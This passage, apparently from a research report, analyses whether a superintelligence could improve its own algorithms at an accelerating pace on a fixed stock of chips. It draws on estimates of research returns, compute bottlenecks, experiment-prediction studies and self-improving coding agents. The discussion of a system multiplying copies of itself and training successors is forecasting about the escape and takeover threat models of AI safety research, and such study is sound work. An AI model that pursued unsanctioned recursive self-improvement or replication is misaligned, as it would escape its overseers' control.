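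Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is a kind of data gain that would be particularly useful on fixed hardware. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and was trained with about 3 percent of the compute used for the teacher. This looks like a thirty-fold gain in efficiency if the compute used to train the teacher is left out.

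A superintelligence could use distillation to make copies of itself that need less compute, so the same chips would run more copies as researchers. Each round would probably yield less than the last, since a network can shrink only so far before it loses abilities. Distillation also can't replace the training of a better successor, because it doesn't produce a model more capable than the best teacher available.

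### Gains after pre-training

Most of these measurements concern pre-training, the initial phase, when a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages, especially reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its successful attempts. They have used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

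Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more training compute. Several earlier techniques applied after pre-training had estimated gains usually equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute each. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models.

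These gains are the strongest evidence against the view that algorithms improve only when compute grows. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, a rise that scale-dependent algorithms alone can't easily explain.

Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which is a drawback on limited hardware. If a system becomes more capable by thinking for ten times as long, the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies of it. Whether this helps AI research depends on how much one better researcher can accomplish compared with ten worse ones.

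The later stages of training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise it has nothing to learn from. Millidge suggests that it started to work well partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to succeed at some of the tasks. Ho thinks the same techniques might have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2. A superintelligence would be far past that threshold for most tasks. But Ho also points to a 2025 study in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms made the curve of improvement steeper, so the gains from better algorithms may grow with compute here too.

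### Research aimed at a fixed machine

People may have found scale-dependent algorithms because those were the ones they were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility in an appendix. They begin with an extreme case of scale-dependence, in which

*capability = min(A, T) × T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" takes the smaller of the two. Suppose *T* is fixed at 10. Improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, from 50 to 100. Improving it any further does nothing until there is more compute, and a superintelligence with brilliant algorithms would be stuck.

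But developers have expected more compute every year, so they have had more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for ones that work well only at small scale. A system that knew its compute was fixed would have the opposite incentive. Cunningham and colleagues think it might find algorithms that make better and better use of small training runs, as university researchers with little money already try to do.

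Progress at fixed scale has been steady, though slower than the headline figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the LSTM experiments, estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same. Patel and Han's combined figure of 1.57 is almost identical, although it includes gains from better data. At either rate, efficiency doubles about every 18 months, compared with every 4.5 months according to the ECI. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, and both mostly reflect methods developed for larger models, so they are closer to a lower estimate of what research aimed at a fixed machine could achieve.

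The nearest thing to such research is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants can't add chips, so every new record has to come from better software. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate, based on interviews with contributors, that each 1 percent speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. Doubling the speed takes about 70 such steps, or roughly $175,000 if the cost per step stays the same.

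That is cheap by the standards of AI companies, and it suggests that people have not run out of improvements even for a small, heavily studied task. The price will probably rise, since contestants tend to take the easy improvements first. The contest also has a single narrow goal that anyone can check in minutes, which makes it much easier than designing a better superintelligence. Some of the winning tricks may work only for a model of that size, and a system with a few thousand chips would have to test which ones still help on its own much larger models.

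## Estimates of the returns to research effort

In the basic growth model, a fully automated loop on fixed hardware accelerates when r is above 1. Nobody can measure r for a superintelligence yet, so researchers estimate it for human researchers by comparing efficiency gains with the research effort that went into them over the same years.

Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers in four years, while the compute needed for a given result falls to 35 percent of its starting level. Research input has doubled once and efficiency has risen about 2.9-fold, or one and a half doublings, so r is about 1.5.

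This ratio works well when both quantities have grown at steady rates for a long time, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. If the field had kept 1,000 researchers throughout, research input would show no doublings and r would come out infinite, even though the researchers had done four more years of work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend the ratio only for rough calculations and fit the full Jones equation where they have enough data.

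### The benchmark from other industries

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found research effort rising and progress per researcher falling sharply across a broad range of industries. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviews the debate that followed and finds considerable agreement about what the data show.

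These findings don't rule out an accelerating loop, because r can be far above 1 while ideas get harder to find. Over about 45 years, chip density doubled some 22 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which makes r about 5. Each doubling of density took only about 15 percent more work than the one before. Forethought cites similar estimates (7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips) and warns that both may be somewhat too high.

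In the American economy as a whole, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15 percent, so the simple ratio is 0.27. Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last, and an AI improving its own algorithms with the same returns would quickly slow down.

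Erdil and colleagues refitted these data and got about 0.25. But research and productivity had both risen so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations would. By the usual statistical standard, they couldn't rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. Any estimate of r, including one for AI, is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the measured research caused the gains.

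### Estimates for software

The best software data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record how much each version improves and how many tests they run on proposed changes. Using the record from 2013 to 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible. They measured research input by the number of tests rather than the number of people, which avoids crediting programmers with gains that came from extra testing.

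For four other fields they had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing relevant papers.

| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Solver speed | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a game | 1.6 |
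| SAT solvers | Solver speed | 3.5 |

None of the four estimates above 1 is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives the most weight to chess because its data are best. The Jones equation has three unknown numbers, so fitting it properly takes at least four measurements of efficiency over time. The researchers had only a single growth rate for each field, so they had to start from assumptions about which values were plausible and adjust them slightly. Such short data series make estimates of r very imprecise but don't bias them in a known direction.

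Forethought also makes a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. It divides 28 percent a year, the median improvement Sherry and Thompson found for problems with a billion items, by growth of about 7 percent a year in American computer science jobs and degrees, which gives an r of around 4. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular skepticism. With Sherry and Thompson's figures for smaller problems, the same calculation gives about 2 for a million items and just under 1 for a thousand.

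Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published newer estimates for three AI fields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025). They measured research input by the number of papers in each field. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues' accelerating loop uses Ho and Whitfill's averages for λ and β.

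| Field | 90 percent interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 |

Chan and colleagues list these intervals without naming the fields. The third is for language models, and Ho and Whitfill place that whole interval above 1. The order in which they discuss the other two fields suggests the match shown here, but that match isn't certain.

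At face value, the result for language models is the best statistical evidence for an accelerating loop, since the first superintelligence will probably be developed from such models. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within the calculation, not the possibility that papers are a poor measure of research or that something other than research caused part of the progress.

### Counting the research

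The number of papers or authors can grow faster or slower than real research effort, which biases estimates of r that rely on these counts. If the count grows faster, the estimate is too low. Suppose efficiency doubles three times while the number of authors in a new field rises from 10 to 80. The number of authors has also doubled three times, so the estimate of r is 1. But if the work that mattered came from a larger research community that only doubled in size, r is 3. New fields are especially prone to this error because they start with so few people.

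Ideas borrowed from other fields make it hard to decide which researchers to count. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network, an idea that owes a great deal to computer vision. Leaving out vision researchers undercounts the effort behind language models, but including all of them counts a lot of irrelevant work. Whether omitting research makes the estimate of r too high or too low depends on how fast that research grew. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so a measure that covers only the companies would make r too low.

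Other errors make r too high. For instance, if companies stop publishing much of their work, paper counts grow more slowly than research does. A simple headcount, however, can make r too low. If a field doubles in size by hiring less able people, its real research effort less than doubles.

### Computing power that grew at the same time

AI researchers also had more compute every year. If the extra experiments produced part of the progress, crediting all of it to researchers overstates r for a system with a fixed stock of chips. This is probably the most serious error for this report's question. Ho and Whitfill's second method, which uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, gives a rough idea of how large it is.

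| | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3× | 1.23 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3.7× | 1.88 |
| Training efficiency of language models | 3× | 1.59 |

If all the progress were due to staff, r would be 1.59/1.23, or about 1.3. But OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59 percent of the total. A more careful calculation, which among other things counts only research staff and includes the company shares they receive, gives about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill average the two figures to get roughly two thirds. They count compute as two thirds of the research input and labour as one third, because in a competitive market a company should spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. The combined input doubled 1.66 times a year, which lowers r to 0.96.

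That is the return when labour and compute grow together. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour grows. Under the same assumption, each doubling of labour adds only a third of a doubling to total research input, so the return to labour alone is about 0.32. The same correction lowers the central estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the loop would fade in all three fields.

Dividing by three is a large correction to base on one company's budget. The share also comes from a time when researchers were salaried people, and it could change a great deal once AI does the work. The correction depends most on how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated this separately in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

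### Gains that the estimates leave out

Paper counts include work on reinforcement learning for language models and on scaffolding, but the efficiency figures mostly cover pre-training. The estimates therefore count this work as research effort but leave out some of the resulting efficiency gains, which makes r too low. The size of the error depends on how fast efficiency has grown. The next table repeats the OpenAI calculation with four of the growth rates from the record of machine learning.

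| Efficiency growth per year | r with staff and compute both growing | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (model size and data held constant) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3× (Ho and Whitfill's figure) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6× (ECI) | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess, with later training) | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The estimates in these rows are rough, because the growth rates cover different years and OpenAI has grown faster than AI research as a whole. Still, the choice of growth rate alone changes r by a factor of five. With compute fixed, r exceeds 1 only if efficiency has been growing more than about 30-fold a year. Some estimates of catch-up progress are that high, but catching up is easier than improving on the best model.

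Using training efficiency in place of inference efficiency adds an error of unknown size. The cleanest estimate of growth in inference efficiency, about threefold a year, is close to Ho and Whitfill's figure for training, so substituting one for the other may not change r much. But the same research community produced both gains, so counting only one makes r too low. The mismatch is worse for reinforcement learning, because the estimate measures how much practice a system needs, and an algorithm that learns from half as many games may use more compute on each.

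Forethought tries to combine several of these corrections. It starts from the estimates for individual fields, multiplies them by up to two to account for later training and faster operation, and perhaps doubles them again for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives an r of roughly 1 to 4, which it then halves to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements. Dividing by three instead of two in the last step, as Ho and Whitfill do, would give about 0.3 to 1.3.

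Even the narrower range of 0.5 to 2 for r allows very different outcomes. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, a system with an r of 0.5 becomes 13 times as efficient after a year, and its growth rate falls throughout. With an r of 2, efficiency becomes infinite in the equation in less than four months.

### Why r has to fall

All these estimates treat r as constant, but it must fall to zero as algorithms approach the limit of what the hardware can do. Linear programming may already show such a decline. The thousandfold speed-up between 1987 and 2001 was ten doublings in 14 years, while the ninefold speed-up over roughly the next two decades was just over three doublings. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both periods, r was about four times as high in the first. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different test problems and nobody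 counted the researchers in the earlier period, but it shows how an average over one period can be a poor guide to the next.

A loop accelerates only while r is above 1, and r can fall below 1 well before the algorithms reach their efficiency ceiling. Suppose the best possible algorithms are about a thousand times as efficient as the ones a system starts with, a gap of ten doublings. If r starts at 1.4 and falls evenly to zero over that gap, it drops below 1 just before the third doubling is complete. The system accelerates until it is about seven times as efficient as at the start, and the remaining gains come more and more slowly. If r instead stayed near 1.4 until the last few doublings, most of the ten doublings would come at an accelerating pace.

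Forethought argues that the ceiling on efficiency is probably far above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Developers will most likely train those systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, so there should be a lot of waste left to remove. This is a good reason to expect large further gains in efficiency, but a weaker reason to expect r to stay above 1, since researchers may still find the later gains much more slowly than the earlier ones. A superintelligence would also start after weaker systems had made some of those gains, so its r may be lower than theirs.

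### From human researchers to a superintelligence

A superintelligence's research would differ from human research in ways that could raise or lower r. New copies of a superintelligence would be exactly as good as the existing ones, unlike new recruits to a human field, so adding copies might reduce average productivity less than adding people does.

An AI workforce would also grow far faster than a human one. A human field that doubles every few years has time to absorb each round of results before the next group of researchers arrives. An AI workforce might double every few weeks, and its members would then choose new projects before they had the results of the old ones. The human data include no growth this fast, so we can't use them to estimate how much it would reduce the value of the extra researchers.

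The biggest difference is that each generation of AI researchers could be smarter than the last, while existing estimates are about adding more people of roughly the same ability. Ho and Whitfill point out that smarter researchers might help much more than additional ones, which would raise r. But measuring progress by intelligence instead of efficiency would probably make past progress look slower, which would lower r. Nobody has good data on either effect. The human estimates are therefore more informative about a superintelligence that multiplies its copies than about one that keeps producing better minds.

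### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of the same messy records will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposed experiment would vary training data and algorithms separately to measure how much each has contributed. Patel and Han did roughly this in 2026, comparing texts and training recipes, and found that better text saved more compute than better training recipes. Ho and Whitfill had suggested that such a result would make an intelligence explosion less likely, though they also noted that AI systems could improve data themselves.

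Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a system can learn a lot from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues partly tested this and found that most improvements except the transformer helped about equally at every size, but their models were tiny by current standards. Ho and Whitfill concede that a full-scale test would need as much compute as a leading training run, which very few organisations can afford.

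The most direct proposal for estimating r is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Past data can't separate the effects of labour and compute because the two grew together, whereas random budgets would vary compute independently of labour. If teams with ten times the compute made only slightly more progress, for example, the researchers' work would account for most past gains, and the division by three would be much too large a reduction. If the researchers were AI agents, the trial could also vary the amount of labour by running more or fewer copies.

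AI companies could also supply better records. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Such figures would replace the guesses about OpenAI's budget with measurements and show how the division changes as AI takes over more of the work.

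## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments stops the loop

Researchers have to test most ideas for improving neural networks. Those tests need chips, which a larger or cleverer workforce doesn't supply. This is the strongest objection to the software feedback loop on limited hardware, and it is why fixing the number of chips lowers the estimates of r so much.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) explains why a sceptic would expect a superintelligence's progress to slow down even if it stopped hopeless experiments early and never left a chip idle. On this view, ideas get harder to find, so each gain takes more experiments than the last. Once the system has got everything it can out of its chips, the number of experiments it can run stops growing. How much this slows progress depends on how far thinking can replace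 testing.

### The ceiling on fixed hardware

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is

*research = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

- *L* is research labour and *C* is experimental compute. Both equal 1 at the start, so research also starts at 1.
- *a* is the weight on labour, here 0.5.
- *ρ* (rho) is how easily one input can replace the other. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1−*ρ*).

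Enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips if ρ is above zero, but not if ρ is below zero. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, a negative ρ makes *L^ρ* shrink towards zero, and the pace of research approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 2 when ρ is −1, so even unlimited labour could only double the pace. When ρ is −0.25, the limit is 0.5^−4, or 16. The table shows how many times faster research goes as labour grows.

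| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

In this model, the ceiling on the loop's speed is proportional to the stock of chips. With ρ at −0.25, a system with a sixteenth of the original compute could never exceed the original pace, however many copies of itself it ran. In the basic growth model, having fewer chips slows the loop but does not cap its speed.

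A low limit on how much extra labour can speed up research still allows a burst of progress. Suppose abundant labour immediately makes research 16 times as fast, so that efficiency doubles in about nine days instead of 4.5 months. If λ and β are both 1 and adding more labour doesn't help, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Efficiency then rises roughly 40-fold in the first year but only doubles in the second.

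A superintelligence might start near its maximum research speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If ρ is −0.4, a thousandfold increase in labour brings research to 85 percent of its maximum speed, so the system would be fast but could accelerate little further.

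### Estimates from other industries

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labour and physical capital range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those values would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in the data often varies only about twofold, while in the loop it would change by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any exact ceiling, because formulas with very different ceilings give similar results when labour grows only tenfold, as the table shows. But data with such a narrow range can't rule out a ceiling either.

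He also points out that labour and capital can replace each other more easily over long periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people gradually invent production methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But they would still need to find a way to do AI research with fewer chips, and finding it might itself take experiments.

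After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Davidson finds it hard to believe that the maximum speed-up is below 10 times, and somewhat doubts that it is below 30. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range rests on an informed guess about the ceiling, which is the point in dispute, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low one.

### Estimates from four AI companies

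Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Their estimate of σ is the percentage increase in compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The more easily a company can replace people with chips, the larger this increase will be.

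Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using two definitions of *C*. In the raw-compute version, *C* is all the compute a company uses for research, and the estimate is 2.58, so labour can readily replace compute. In the frontier-experiment version, *C* is the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its own largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

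The two results interpret the same shift in the companies' spending, from wages towards compute, in different ways. Compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, and when buyers spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting cheaper, they are using it to replace something else. But the largest training runs were also growing. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest runs become a hundred times bigger, an experiment on that scale costs ten times as much. Buyers probably can't do without something if they spend a growing share of their money on it even as it gets more expensive. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

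| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but one estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 0.89. Because this is below 1, it implies that labour can no longer fully make up for missing chips. With equal weights on labour and compute, adding labour alone could speed up research by at most about 300-fold, a limit that would matter only late in the loop.

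The frontier-experiment estimate has a more serious problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

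It is unfortunate that the data are so weak, because σ makes a great difference to the loop. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions for explosive growth on fixed hardware:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the basic growth model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input has to exceed 1. With a share of one third, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

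### Whether better algorithms supply more experiments

These conditions assume that a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Davidson objects that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. When both inputs double, research doubles whatever σ is. The loop would then accelerate if r is above 1, even if labour can't replace experiments at all.

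This reply fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a useful test takes 1 percent as much compute as the final training run, and the system has enough research compute for 100 tests. After its algorithms become twice as efficient, it could repeat the old tests with half the compute. But it will also use the better algorithms to train a successor with twice the effective compute, and a test at 1 percent of that scale needs twice the effective compute too. The two changes cancel, so the system can still run only 100 tests.

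A system could avoid the shortage of computing power for a while by postponing a more capable successor. It would hold capability fixed, find ways to train and run models at that level with less computing power, and use what it saved to run more tests and more copies of itself. This could make its models much more efficient, but some of the improvements might not work in the larger successor it eventually trains.

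Davidson also argues that if frontier-scale experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer frontier-scale experiments were possible, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because researchers had more total compute every year and some of the gains they found were scale-dependent.

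### Small tests and large models

Researchers can run experiments much smaller than the final model if small experiments predict the results of large ones. If they can learn as much from a test a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their frontier-experiment version and show that it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if it is constant. A constant factor makes research faster, but the system would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests to keep the loop accelerating.

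Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones has a mixed record. The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws both came from fitting curves to smaller runs, and Kaplan's held up poorly as models grew. The transformer, unlike most improvements, helps more at larger scales, so small tests may work well for ordinary improvements but be least reliable for the rare, very valuable ones.

Fixed hardware makes it somewhat easier to predict from small tests how an algorithm will behave in a full-size training run. People have had to make such predictions for runs larger than anyone has tried. A system with a constant stock of chips would keep making final runs that use about the same amount of computation, so it could compare each one with the small tests that preceded it and correct its prediction method.

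Developers currently spend far more on exploration than on final models. Denain and Wu's Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attributes only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and other development work. The article also cites evidence of this pattern in documents from MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public.

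Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that these two companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they could learn from others' work. Evidently, a developer with relatively little hardware can't avoid testing by copying others. But spending doesn't show how many of the experiments were necessary, since a company may find it cheaper to run ten experiments than to pay an expert to work out which one is worth running.

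That calculation is changing as AI labour gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, so it may still be modest. Even so, OpenAI now thinks it worthwhile to run AI programmers on chips that could have run experiments.

### Smarter choices of experiment

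A smarter workforce might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. If that is right, the gap between median and top human researchers is alone enough to produce a speed-up as large as the ceiling at a ρ of −0.4.

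*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the effect directly. AI models attempted eight machine-learning problems, with 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip for each attempt. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem. A model that needed 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour result would have a "compute multiplier" of 2.

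The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Better judgement can therefore replace a lot of experimental compute, at least on small problems.

Most of that improvement took models from incompetence to the level of a good human researcher, so it doesn't show how much further judgement can improve. The quality of the models' final results also rose more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a structural component new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip leaves little opportunity for invention.

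The problems also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. Researchers working on a successor to a superintelligence might have no clear score, since nobody knows exactly how to measure the abilities they want.

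### Predicting results without running the experiment

A system that could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models could tell which of two research ideas would work better. The models did no better than chance, but a system designed for the task did much better. Chan and colleagues cite the work as a case where AI sometimes predicts more accurately than human experts.

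Newer models can also predict numerical results to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. A simple method is to guess that the score will stay the same as last time. The best models have closed about half the gap between that method's error and the smallest possible error, which is above zero because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030.

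In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where good predictions come from. They asked language models to predict how much each change would help in 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the real one.

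On one small language model, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61 with low reasoning effort and only 0.65 with maximum effort. With low effort and records of past experiments on the same small model, it scored 0.89. Records from other models also helped, but less, raising the average score across five small language models from 0.63 to 0.73.

Better predictions helped the system choose which experiments to run. When it could run only three of 16 proposed experiments, records from the same setting cut the average loss from missing the best one by 58 percent. But over eight rounds of research on the small language model, the best improvement it found with the records was only 16 percent larger than the best it found without them.

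A superintelligence with a large archive of experiments might therefore need far fewer new ones. The archive would help most with familiar kinds of change and less with fundamentally new designs, which may bring the largest gains. The small benefit from extra reasoning effort is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because letting a model think for longer is different from having a more intelligent model. Without any records, the 13 models that Wang and colleagues compared ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, so the model's ability clearly matters.

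### How far judgement could replace trials

Getting better at choosing which ideas to test can save only so much computing power if the supply of ideas stays the same. If one idea in 20 works and all tests use the same amount of computing power, perfect judgement reduces the average number of tests per working idea from 20 to one. The number can't fall further unless the system trusts a prediction without testing it. Coming up with better ideas has no such limit, because a single test can then confirm a much larger gain.

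Random variation also makes small improvements hard to confirm. Suppose the results of identical training runs have a standard deviation of 1 percent. To show that a change brings a 0.5 percent improvement, by the usual standard of two standard errors, a researcher needs about 32 runs of each version. A 0.25 percent improvement takes about 128. As the large improvements run out, each remaining one takes more runs to confirm. A superintelligence could reduce the number of runs by measuring more precisely or testing many changes together, but it couldn't eliminate the variation by reasoning alone.

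Thinking also uses chips. Davidson mentions the extreme case of AI researchers who replace experiments entirely by doing a neural network's calculations in their heads. This works only with unlimited labour. On real chips, running the experiment directly would take far less compute. Moving chips from thinking to experiments helps, but only once. If half the chips run researchers and those researchers come to need only a tenth of the compute, the system can keep the same number of researchers and raise the share of chips available for experiments from 50 to 95 percent, which nearly doubles the number of experiments.

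Davidson's broadest reply is that AI can keep improving if even one route to progress avoids the bottleneck. A system might improve through better scaffolding, better training data or cleverly designed small tests, and it would choose whichever route needed the least compute. But each route may stop producing gains, and one that needs few experiments may not lead to a much more capable successor. In 2025 Davidson himself estimated only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

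Even if labour can't replace experiments at all, the loop can continue as long as the system keeps learning more from each one. Suppose r is 1 when labour and compute grow together. Progress then stays steady if the value of each experiment doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency does. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Jaffe and Sherburn's data, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025, almost exactly the rate needed. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 15.7 points, the loop would have faded.

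The recent figure has a confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the same calculation allows anything from a clearly accelerating loop to a fading one. The figure also covers less than a year of models working on small problems. A superintelligence would start with much better judgement than any of these models, which would make its first experiments more productive but might leave it less room to improve.

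## Experiments in which AI systems improve algorithms on a fixed budget

Some tests give an AI system a fixed amount of hardware, time or money and the whole job of improving an algorithm, including choosing good experiments. The job might be to make a training program faster. These tests come closer than any other evidence to running the software feedback loop itself. But in most of them, the improved algorithm is not part of the system that improved it, so they run only half of the loop.

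### One-off and recursive gains

Suppose an AI agent (a language model with scaffolding that lets it write and run code) makes a sorting program twice as fast. The gain is one-off, because the agent has not become better at speeding up programs. The gain would be recursive if the agent improved its own code and could then find the next improvement more easily.

The system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) is a single agent that edits its own code, so getting better at coding can help it make later edits. According to the paper, a system in which one agent redesigns another is not self-improving, because the agent doing the redesigning never changes.

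In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes a four-level scale from Weco, a start-up that builds research agents.

- **Level 0:** AI can run the improvement loop, but people improve the system faster by hand.
- **Level 1:** The loop is more cost-effective than human research.
- **Level 2:** The improved agent is also a better improver.
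- **Level 3:** Progress keeps getting faster on the same budget.

Only Level 3 is an accelerating loop as the growth models define it. A loop at Level 2 could still fade if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the agent's ability to find them.

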